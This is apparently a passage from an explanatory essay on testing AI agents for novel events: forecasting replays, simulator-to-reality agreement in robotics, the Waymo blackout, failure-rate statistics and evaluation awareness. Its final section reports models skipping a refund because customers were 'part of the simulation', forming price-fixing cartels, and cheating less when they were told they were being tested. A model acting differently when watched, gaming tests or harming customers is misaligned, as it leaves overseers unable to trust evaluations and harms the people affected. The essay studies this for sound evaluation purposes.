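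Judgements of plausibility can also fail because details make a story easier to picture, even though each one makes it less likely. Sabotage by a dismissed night-shift worker can't be more probable than sabotage in general, though it may sound more convincing. A language model that rates plausibility, as GPT-5.5 does for AGNI, learned what is plausible from text about the past. It may therefore give low ratings to events that nobody has written about, which are the events most likely to be new to an agent.

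### Replaying real events in FutureSim

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, May 2026) makes the fullest use of the standard that an event must have happened. It replays the news in order and has agents predict what comes next. The simulation starts on 24 December 2025. Agents can search about 7.1 million articles from before that date, and another 244,000 arrive over the next three months. They forecast the answers to 330 questions, such as who will become Nepal's prime minister, and the answers emerged between 1 January and 28 March 2026. An agent can revise its forecasts any number of times before moving to the next day. When an answer emerges, the agent sees it and its score.

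For each question, the agent names up to five possible answers and gives each a probability. The score is

skill score = 1 − sum of (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. In one forecast that Goel and colleagues published, GPT-5.5 gave Balendra Shah, who became prime minister, a 34% chance, and four other people 18%, 12%, 8% and 5%. This scores 1 − (0.66² + 0.18² + 0.12² + 0.08² + 0.05²) = 0.51. Giving no answer scores 0, and certainty about a wrong answer scores −1.

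GPT-5.5 did best of the five models, and its top answer was correct for 25% of the questions. The three open-weight models scored below zero in their usual software, so they would have scored higher by not answering. Software that managed their memory and guided them through each day raised their scores above zero.

Some of GPT-5.5's success came from adapting to the news. Without new articles during the simulation, its accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%. But it reached 31.2% when the researchers asked it each question separately, one day before the answer emerged, so it hadn't made full use of the news during the simulation. In another experiment, every agent started with the weakest model's poor forecasts. None got back to a score of zero, even though feedback showed them their scores were negative.

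A real event isn't necessarily novel. FutureSim mostly tests how agents handle uncertainty about familiar kinds of event. For example, 75 of its questions are about sport, and a sensible forecaster doesn't assume that a particular team will win the Super Bowl, so the result contradicts no assumption. Some of FutureSim's 78 questions about war and conflict may come closer to a structural surprise.

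Agents in FutureSim also can't change what happens. An agent could predict a power cut, for example, but couldn't start a generator. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting so they wouldn't have to simulate how the world would respond to the agent.

Taking questions from the news biases them toward events that happened, because journalists mostly report those. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes this problem in earlier benchmarks. It may also have affected DeepSeek V4 Pro's results in FutureSim, where the model often lost points by predicting that nothing would happen, for example that nobody would get a vacant post. Such predictions would probably have been right more often if people had written the questions before knowing the outcomes.

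### What the models may already know

A replay works only if the agent has no information about how events turned out. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's knowledge, but Paleka and colleagues found these dates unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 at first responded that it had no information on when the American and Chinese presidents had met that year. After the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this could have been a guess, because in October reporters were already discussing a November visit.

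Search engines can also show agents information from after the simulated date. In one trial run of FutureSim, an agent on the simulated date of 30 January searched for the favourites in the women's downhill at the Winter Olympics. The search service Brave returned a page dated 9 January that listed the medal winners, although the race took place on 8 February. Someone had updated the page without changing its date. Goel and colleagues therefore gave the agents frozen copies of news articles and no access to the internet.

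Memory does the most damage on the events that novelty benchmarks most want to include. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a forecast as a mixture of an honest estimate and the remembered outcome, where *w* is the weight on memory. The squared error then falls by

reduction in error = (honest error)² × w × (2 − w)

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given an event a 10% chance, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.9² = 0.81. If the model gives half the weight to a memory that the event happened, its forecast rises to 55% and its squared error falls by three quarters, to about 0.20. For an easily predicted event, which the model would have forecast at 90% without memory, the squared error would be only 0.01, so even a perfect memory could reduce it by no more than 0.01.

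The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events from before its cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie ran a similar comparison on five models, using only events the models couldn't have memorised, and it wrongly suggested leakage in four of them. This happens because models have more information about the period just before their cutoff, so they forecast the following weeks better than later months. Zhang and Stadie instead test for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or compare the model with another that can't have seen the answers. They found one sign of leakage among current models. In five models that the usual check would have flagged, they found no significant leakage at the dates they tested.

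Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events is not a dependable fix. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't reliably judge which parts of their knowledge come from after a given date. FutureSim's current questions will therefore be of little use for testing models trained on news from early 2026, and Goel and colleagues plan to replace them as new models appear.

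### Unknown unsafe scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is an international standard for driver assistance and automated driving. It covers harm from a system that works as built but isn't good enough, such as one that misreads an unusual scene. It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The most troublesome group is "unknown unsafe", the scenarios that nobody has thought of and the car doesn't handle safely.

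*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the standard's requirements for developers, who must test the hazardous scenarios they know about and show that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. Recommended methods for the unknown scenarios include exploring real roads and testing a fleet of cars for a long time. Developers must also keep monitoring the cars after release.

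One example in the standard is a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind. The acceptable rate comes from human driving:

distance between collisions = (distance driven per year) / (rear-end collisions per year)

Suppose a country's drivers cover 600 billion kilometres a year and have 200,000 rear-end collisions, or one every 3 million kilometres. If cases of unwanted braking occur independently and at a constant rate, developers would need about 9 million kilometres without any to be 95% confident that they are rarer than rear-end collisions, because e^(−9/3) is about 0.05.

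Nobody has to imagine the scenarios for this test, because the cars encounter them on the road in roughly the proportions in which they occur. But the distance required can be impractical. If the harm occurs once every 500 million kilometres, the same calculation requires 1.5 billion kilometres of driving. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways to shorten such tests and found substantial shortcomings in all of them, and no alternative that could fully replace road testing. A successful road test also doesn't identify the unknown scenarios, so a benchmark author can't use it to choose which ones to inject.

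"Foreseeable" has a narrower role in ISO 21448, which according to ISO covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use. Climbing into the back seat would probably fall outside the standard, although drivers have done this. Cyberattacks and faulty electronics are left to other standards, so a benchmark that took its scenarios only from ISO 21448 would omit many of the equipment failures an agent is most likely to meet.

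An unknown scenario isn't necessarily hard. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) points out that developers can't anticipate every rare case, but that some rare cases are easy even for a system that has never seen them.

### How published scenarios age

Road-safety engineers want to turn unknown scenarios into known ones. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that builds simulated scenes, such as a cluttered narrow passage, and runs navigation software in them. When the software crosses a safety limit, the system flags the scene as unknown and unsafe. Engineers then study the scene, which makes it known, and change the software until it handles the scene safely.

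The same process gradually makes a benchmark less useful. Once its creators publish an event, developers can write code to handle it, and descriptions of it can enter the next model's training data. The event is still novel by Molineaux and colleagues' definition, because the difference between the two environments hasn't changed, but by Boult and colleagues' definition it is no longer novel to an agent that has practised on it.

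An evaluator could measure this ageing with the kind of comparison Zhang and Stadie use. Suppose a new model handles 80% of the published events and 65% of fresh events from the same generator. An older model, trained before publication, handles 60% and 55%. The published events seem slightly easier, since the older model also does five points better on them. The other ten points of the new model's 15-point difference probably come from familiarity, as long as the published events would otherwise have been easier by the same amount for both models.

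Adding new questions keeps a benchmark from going out of date as quickly. Epoch AI describes ForecastBench, whose questions are about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers, but researchers have to wait for the results. *Are LLMs Prescient?* presents a benchmark that generates new questions from each day's news. Both methods provide new answers but not necessarily new kinds of event, so a developer who has seen many questions about elections can predict what the next one will look like.

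### How to compare the standards

None of the benchmarks described so far reports a direct comparison of these standards, but researchers could run one. On 1 January, five teams could each use a different standard to choose 50 events for the warehouse agent, relying only on information available that day. Several agents would take all 250 tests and then work in real warehouses for a year while the researchers recorded every surprise.

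A good set of tests would contain events resembling many of the year's surprises, and its scores would predict which agents coped best. If every agent could handle the test events, the scores would not predict this, however realistic the events were. The researchers should also include 50 randomly generated changes, unchecked for realism. If those predicted performance just as well, evaluators could worry less about realism.

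A year may not be long enough, because the most serious events are rare. A team that included a flood shouldn't lose credit because no flood came. The researchers could instead ask which standard would have led a team in 2019 to include a pandemic. Documents from the time, such as companies' emergency plans and regulators' stress scenarios, would be better evidence of what seemed plausible then than the judgements of experts and language models today. Experts now know that a pandemic happened, and language models have been trained on text about it, so their judgements are unreliable for the same reason that a replay is.

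## Whether results in simulation predict results in deployment

A test can contain the right events and still mislead if agents handle them differently in the simulator than in deployment. Predictive validity is how well test scores predict performance in deployment. People who say a simulator has predictive validity may mean that it ranks agents in the right order, that it gives their real failure rates, or that it reveals the kinds of failure that will occur.

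A simulator can do one of these well and another badly. Suppose delivery robot A fails on 5% of real deliveries and robot B on 10%, always because they lose their network connection. Three hypothetical simulators each get something wrong.

| | A's failure rate | B's failure rate | Cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real deliveries | 5% | 10% | Lost connection |
| Simulator X | 20% | 40% | Lost connection |
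| Simulator Y | 8% | 7% | Lost connection |
| Simulator Z | 5% | 10% | Dropped parcels |

A buyer who used Simulator X would choose the better robot, but an insurer who trusted its failure rates would charge about four times too much. Simulator Y gives the right average failure rate, 7.5%, but a buyer who used it would choose the worse robot. Simulator Z matches both real rates, but engineers who relied on it would buy better grippers and still lose just as many deliveries. The new grippers would prevent failures only in the simulator, so its rates would no longer match the real ones.

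### Measuring agreement in robotics

The best measurements come from robotics, where researchers can test the same policy on the same task in a simulator and on a real robot. A policy is the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Researchers usually report the Pearson correlation, *r*, which is 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. A simulator that halved every success rate would still have a correlation of 1, so a high correlation does not show that the simulated success rates are accurate.

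It doesn't guarantee that the simulator ranks policies correctly either, as *SimFoundry* (2026) points out. Many robotics papers therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy, researchers find the other policies that the simulator wrongly places above or below it, take the largest real gap in success rate, and average these gaps over all the policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 90%, 80% and 50%. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. If it swaps the bottom two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.3 + 0.3)/3 = 0.2, because the real gap between them is larger.

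Viola's *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) credits Kadian and colleagues with introducing the simulation-to-reality correlation in 2020. Li and colleagues introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) in 2024 with SIMPLER, a simulator that imitates real robot experiments. Across six policies, results from SIMPLER's best-known version had a correlation with real results of 0.976 for picking up a drinks can, 0.942 for drawers and 0.855 for moving one object near another. A less demanding method, comparing a policy's actions with recorded ones, had correlations of only 0.23 to 0.46.

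SIMPLER's scores matched real results much less closely in trials from AutoEval, a system that runs and scores robot experiments automatically. The correlation was 0.45 over six policies and four tasks. Viola calculates that using SIMPLER to choose a policy for each task would have lost an average of 41.5 percentage points of success compared with the best choices, while using the policy with the best real average on every task would have lost 25.5. That policy also had the highest average score in SIMPLER, so the simulator was useful for choosing one policy for all four tasks but harmful for choosing a different one for each.

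### Gemini Robotics in a video simulator

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physics simulator with Veo, Google DeepMind's video generator, trained further on recordings of robots. Given a picture of the scene and the robot's planned movements, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would see next. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and this continues for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

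The researchers compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, such as putting a snack bar in the top pocket of a lunch bag. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, including instructions with spelling mistakes or in another language. They then ran the same combinations on real robots.

To create the unfamiliar scenes, an image editor added a coloured cloth or a soft toy, or replaced the object the robot had to handle with one it had not seen in training. The researchers built these scenes physically and tested five versions of the policy in them. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials. The table gives the agreement between simulated and real success rates, as Viola lists it.

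| Scene | Policies | Correlation | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 8 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| New background | 5 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Small soft toy added | 5 | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Large soft toy added | 5 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| New object to handle | 5 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

The simulator ranked the policies well in familiar scenes and least accurately when the robot had to handle new objects, partly because all five policies did badly with those objects, which left little difference between them to predict. But the new-object result matters most to someone testing for novelty, and a correlation of 0.56 across five policies is weak evidence for choosing between them.

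The simulator was better at predicting which changes would cause trouble than at predicting success rates. For the best policy, it correctly ranked new objects as the hardest change, new backgrounds as the next hardest and added toys as the easiest. But its success rates were too low in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes, so a company using them as forecasts would have expected too many failures.

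Choromanski and colleagues also have some evidence that simulation can predict how a robot will fail. In the simulator, a robot told to put a pink brush in a bowl reached instead for a banana, which was more familiar. In a deliberate search for dangerous behaviour, a robot told to quickly grab a red block touched a person's hand, and another closed a laptop with scissors still on it. The researchers recreated the dangerous scenes with props, and the real robot did the same things.

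In these examples, a simulator revealed real failures before anyone got hurt. But individual examples don't show how many simulated failures would never happen in deployment or how many real ones the simulator would miss. An eight-second video can't show a failure that takes a minute to develop. The video model also sometimes makes an object appear from nowhere, which could cause failures that no real robot would have.

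### Later robot simulators

Some later simulators agree more closely with real results. *RoboWorld* (2026) compares a learned simulator with RoboArena, a leaderboard of policies tested on real robots. The simulated tests took only 100 hours on an H100, a type of AI chip. Across eight policies, the correlation was 0.989, the highest of four versions of the comparison. Viola's list includes correlations from 0.876 to 0.944 for versions that used a different AI judge or simply counted successes.

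*DREAM* (2026) shows that a simulator can rank policies correctly and still misestimate how often they succeed. It compares three types of policy on two tasks. Simulated and real success rates had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, and the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) was zero on both tasks. Yet simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points below real success in every case but one. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations, but its simulated scores were slightly too high, so adding ten points to every score, which would bring *DREAM*'s results closer to reality, would make these less accurate.

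Good agreement in one simulator is also little evidence of good agreement in another. Viola collected figures from *SimFoundry* in which that system's correlations averaged 0.918 over four tasks with five policies, while those of an earlier system, PolaRiS, averaged 0.14. SimFoundry's developers ran this comparison and had an interest in the result.

Viola also works out how much someone could lose by trusting a correlation. With eight policies and a correlation of 0.88, as in the Veo study, the worst possible simulator could lead someone to choose a policy at least 70 percentage points below the best one. Even RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 allows a loss of 26 points. With 15 policies, a correlation of 0.9 sets no limit on the loss. The MMRV limits the loss more tightly, and the Veo study's value of 0.03 keeps it to 24 points. These are worst cases, and a simulator with random errors will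 usually do far better, but they are still a reason to publish the full results instead of one number.

Such calculations cover only the policies and tasks in the study, but people mostly use simulators to judge new ones. Viola calculates that if tasks were drawn at random, researchers would need 120 of them, with no simulator mistakes, to be 95% confident that choices based on the simulator would stay within five points of the best on new tasks. The robot studies with full published results have at most 17 tasks.

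These results are even harder to extend to agents that must recover from a surprise. In the Veo study, the unfamiliar object was there from the start and nothing broke partway through. Among agents of similar ability, skill at ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of adaptation, so a simulator that ranks them well on ordinary tasks may rank their recoveries badly. Plant simulators also rely on digital twins, which can differ from the real plant. For shops run by language models, the simulated and real versions differed too much for a fair comparison.

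### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had prepared its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's own account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But a car that was unsure could ask a person to confirm that it was safe to go. This person advises the car but doesn't take control of it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

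The robotaxis coped fairly well at first. By evening they were encountering many more dark traffic signals, and requests arrived faster than the remote team could answer them. Cars waited at intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and some stopped in the middle. According to an article from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, some robotaxis were blocking others, so a remote team might have to free them in a particular order.

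Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stopped more than once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 robotaxis stuck for two minutes or more, but that figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. Dividing the stoppages by the 7,000 crossings wouldn't give a failure rate, because a car may have stopped for several minutes and then crossed successfully.

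The delays also affected the emergency services. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one staff member was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor finally phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the roads. In January a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

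Waymo then paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It hadn't done so earlier partly because it wanted passengers to finish their trips, and the power company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. KQED reports 62 cases in which Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve a car, and two in which emergency workers moved one.

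### One dark signal and a hundred

A few invented numbers show why a test with one dark signal could miss this failure. Suppose one robotaxi a minute reaches each dark signal, and one car in ten asks for help. Ten assistants are free and each request takes two minutes, so the team can answer five requests a minute. If requests arrive evenly, the results after half an hour are:

| Dark signals | Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
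|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | None |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | None |
| 60 | 6 | 30 | 6 minutes |
| 100 | 10 | 150 | 30 minutes |

The team keeps up when up to 50 signals are dark. With more, the queue grows every minute, even though the cars drive as well as before. In a real city, the waiting cars would also block traffic and other robotaxis, which this calculation leaves out.

A simulator containing one car and one dark signal could predict that car's behaviour perfectly and never produce a queue. To reveal the failure, it would have to include the whole fleet, the remote team and perhaps the emergency hotline. Waymo had planned for dark signals, but it had designed the confirmation checks on the assumption that help would come quickly, and this time it didn't. Smaller real outages hadn't revealed the problem either.

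### What Waymo changed

Waymo updated its cars to use information about regional outages. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), product director Chinmay Jain explains that the company can now send instructions to the whole fleet, so cars at dark signals don't need to contact the remote team. This removes the cause of the queue of requests to that team. If Waymo only hired more assistants, a queue would still form once enough signals went dark.

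The company also told city supervisors in March that it had revised its response to outages and improved staffing for major incidents, but gave no figures for extra staff. It had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars across the country. It did not commit to connecting its software to the city's warnings about areas to avoid.

These changes address blackouts, but other events can still strand many cars at once. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. According to KQED, more than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks show. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November, after several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets.

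Waymo told the March hearing that, compared with human drivers, its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse. A fleet can have a low crash rate and still block an ambulance, so a forecast has to specify which failures it covers.

### Waymo's world model

In February, Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, which simulates rare events. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. Engineers can change the car's route, the road layout, other drivers or the weather, and can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulated drive. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

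The announcement shows that the model can generate unusual scenes, but it includes no comparison between the car's simulated and real behaviour, so it provides no measured evidence for any of the three kinds of prediction. Waymo may have made such comparisons privately.

Flooding shows why the comparison would be useful. In April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down and then drove into a flooded section of road, according to The Next Web (2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems because of the fault, according to a letter from NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator. The incident doesn't prove that the simulator failed, because Waymo might not have tested that kind of flood, or might have found the problem and not yet fixed it. But an image of a flooded street is not enough to show that a simulator predicts what a car will do there.

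### How much a clean record proves

Even a perfect simulator can run only a finite number of trials. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)^300, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives almost the same answer:

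95% upper bound ≈ 3 / (number of trials without a failure)

To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 trials, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. A simulator might run these overnight, but the result would only limit the failure rate in simulation. Only a comparison with results from deployment can show whether the real rate is similar.

Uncertainty is also large when some trials fail. In NVIDIA's example, a robot succeeds in 90% of 70 trials, and the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 80.5% to 95.9%. With 1,030 trials, the interval narrows to 88.0% to 91.8%.

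The rule of three doesn't hold when failures are correlated. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 30 batches of ten, and the trials in each batch succeed or fail together because they share a server. The evaluator then has only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%. Similarly, thousands of successful crossings in small outages would be little evidence of how the cars would perform in a city-wide blackout, when they all need the same remote team.

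Correlation between failures also changes how much harm a given failure rate causes. If 1,000 cars each fail independently on 1% of days, about ten will fail on a typical day, and a small recovery team can collect them. If they all fail together on one day in 100, the average rate is the same, but the team has to collect 1,000 cars that day.

A different problem arises when conditions change after testing. Suppose the agent passed its 300 trials in dry weather, and 10% of its work will now be in snow. The trials put no limit on its failure rate in snow, so the upper bound on its overall failure rate becomes 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%. More trials in dry weather cannot bring this bound below 10%.

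### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

The rule of three concerns how often an agent fails. *Blind-Spot Mass* extends Good–Turing estimation, a method for estimating the probability that the next failure will be of a kind nobody has recorded. If 40 of the 1,000 incidents in a log are of kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 40/1,000, or 4%.

Each of the 40 one-off incidents is of a type that does not appear among the other 999 incidents in the log, so 4% of incidents would have looked new to someone who had seen all the rest. The next incident should have about the same chance of looking new, provided that it occurs under the same conditions.

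The 4% is a share of incidents, not trips. If an incident happens once every 10,000 trips, a new type should appear about once every 250,000 trips. The estimate doesn't indicate how serious the new type will be, and careless sorting can hide a new type. For example, a clerk could have filed the San Francisco stoppages under "dark traffic signal", a type Waymo already knew, and missed the new problem with the queue.

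Correlated failures distort this estimate too. Suppose a blackout adds 1,593 stoppages of one new type to the log. The estimate falls to 40/2,593, or 1.5%, although the company has learned nothing about other kinds of failure. Counting the blackout as one event gives a more sensible estimate of 41/1,001, or 4.1%.

The old incident log may not be much use when conditions change. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes how Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities. We can't tell from incidents in San Francisco how many new types will occur in a city with different roads and weather. New software can also remove old failures and introduce others. A log of simulated incidents is even more limited, because it can only help estimate how many new types the simulator would eventually produce.

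### Registering forecasts before deployment

Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by publishing forecasts before deployment and scoring them afterwards. For a set of warehouse agents, they would record the expected ranking, a range for each agent's failure rate, and a list of likely failure types with probabilities. The forecasts should also cover failures that affect many agents at once, for example by predicting how many agents will be waiting for human help if half the warehouses lose power.

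The agents would then work in many warehouses for a year. People who hadn't seen the forecasts would sort the incidents into types, counting a shared failure as one event but recording everyone it affected. The researchers would score each claim separately:

- **Ranking:** how much real performance a buyer would lose by choosing the agent that did best in the simulator.
- **Failure rates:** how often the real rates fall within the forecast ranges, and how wide those ranges are. A range from 0% to 100% is always right and never useful.
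- **Kinds of failure:** what share of the real incidents, and of the harm they caused, came from types on the list, and how many listed types never occurred.

Evaluators should compare the simulator's forecasts with simple ones based on last year's incident log or the agents' scores on ordinary tasks. If a simple forecast predicts deployment results just as well, the simulator adds little.

Two problems could spoil the study. Companies usually deploy only the agents that do well in simulation, which leaves too narrow a range of scores to test whether the simulator ranks agents correctly. The researchers would need to include some weaker agents in warehouses where mistakes do little harm. Developers will also fix the failures that a simulator reveals, so its correct predictions will look like false alarms. Small, supervised trials of an unrepaired copy of each agent would show whether those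 failures would have happened in deployment.

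## Whether agents behave differently when they recognise a simulation

Even an accurate simulator can mislead evaluators if the agent realises that nothing real is at stake. Simulation awareness, which researchers often call "evaluation awareness", is an agent's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. The test hides problems if this awareness makes the agent more careful and exaggerates them if it makes the agent careless.

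### Why a crisis is a clue

Serious failures are common in tests and rare at work, so a failure is itself evidence of a test. By Bayes' rule, an agent should revise its suspicion as follows:

odds of a test after a failure = (odds before) × (chance of the failure in a test) / (chance of the failure at work)

Suppose an agent running a plant thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a test, or odds of 1 to 9. Then a pump fails in the first hour. If a pump fails that early in half of all tests but in only 1 in 1,000 real deployments, the odds that it is in a test become 1/9 × 0.5/0.001, or about 56 to 1. The agent should now be about 98% sure that it is in a test.

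Evaluators could make failures rarer. If 1% of test runs contained one, the same pump failure would raise the agent's suspicion to just 53%. But evaluators would need about 10,000 runs, instead of 200, to observe 100 failures.

The same reasoning can mislead an agent in a real emergency. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of real transcripts and asked which was a test. It tended to pick conversations with harmful requests over ordinary coding sessions. An agent that is less careful in tests could do serious damage if it mistook a real fire for a test.

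Anthropic has withheld some results because of this problem. Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the report published with the model. Three families of scenarios gave the model a chance to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. The model remarked on being tested so often that Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative of a real crisis.

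### A refund for a simulated customer

In Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, an agent used simulation awareness as an excuse. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a refund for a faulty item "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". The quotation doesn't show whether the customer got the money.

It also does not show that the model would have paid a real customer. Andon Labs thinks Fable 5 often uses the simulation to rationalise what it is already inclined to do. In one run, the model ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it to a competitor as "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. If recognising the simulation were enough to make the model act unethically, it should have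 been willing to commit fraud too.

In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. Comparing two models also can't isolate the effect of recognising a simulation, because the models differ in many other ways. To isolate that effect, researchers need to vary how aware a single model is that it's in a simulation.

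### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and mentioning it does not always mean the model acts differently. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured the awareness of being tested in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways, and compared ordinary tests of safety and skill with real ChatGPT conversations.

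| Measure | Ordinary tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the model, when asked, classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasons about how people are overseeing it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in a safety test | 1.2–26.8% (safety tests only) | 0.018% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise almost every test when asked, often from clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. But it rarely mentioned this unprompted in its reasoning, so counting such mentions can greatly underestimate how often a model can recognise a test.

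Still, models' remarks about being tested have become more common. Anthropic found significantly more of them in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. Sonnet 5 also did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of good conduct, and part of that improvement could come from recognising tests more often. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

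Anthropic has also tried to measure how often awareness of a test influences a model's decisions. During safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored how far this awareness had shaped what the model did. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the scores linked awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models.

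As cheema points out, the 43% does not measure the direction or size of the effect. Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of transcripts. If awareness prevented misconduct in a tenth of the 43%, the rate without awareness would be 6.3%. If awareness instead caused half of the misconduct, the rate without it would be 1%.

### Experiments that change awareness

Researchers can reduce a model's awareness of being tested by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity while it works. Anthropic weakened several patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that when some of these patterns were weakened, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on believing it was being tested.

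The effect was narrower in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a guide to that model's system card, reports that steering the model to be less aware of being tested made it cooperate more with people who wanted to misuse it. The steering had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

Steering is imperfect evidence because a pattern that responds to fake content may also help a model recognise a swindler. Weakening that pattern could make the model more gullible, so it would cooperate with misuse even if it had never considered that it was being tested. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the steered model also becomes worse at spotting ordinary scams.

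A simpler experiment is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. One version began with an extra sentence saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring "agent behaviour".

| Model | Cheated without the sentence | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
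| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the sentence, the newer model cheated 23 points less often than the older one, and with it, 46 points less often. An evaluator using an obvious test would therefore have seen twice the improvement. These results come from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, reached a different result with six models. Their tests are especially relevant to equipment failures because the agents had to decide how to respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's objective did. The success rate moved substantially in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

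The results of the two experiments may be compatible. The sentence peralice added mentioned a benchmark but also implied that the benchmark measured conduct, so Fable 5.2 may have responded to that implication. To check this, peralice could instead tell the model that the benchmark measures speed.

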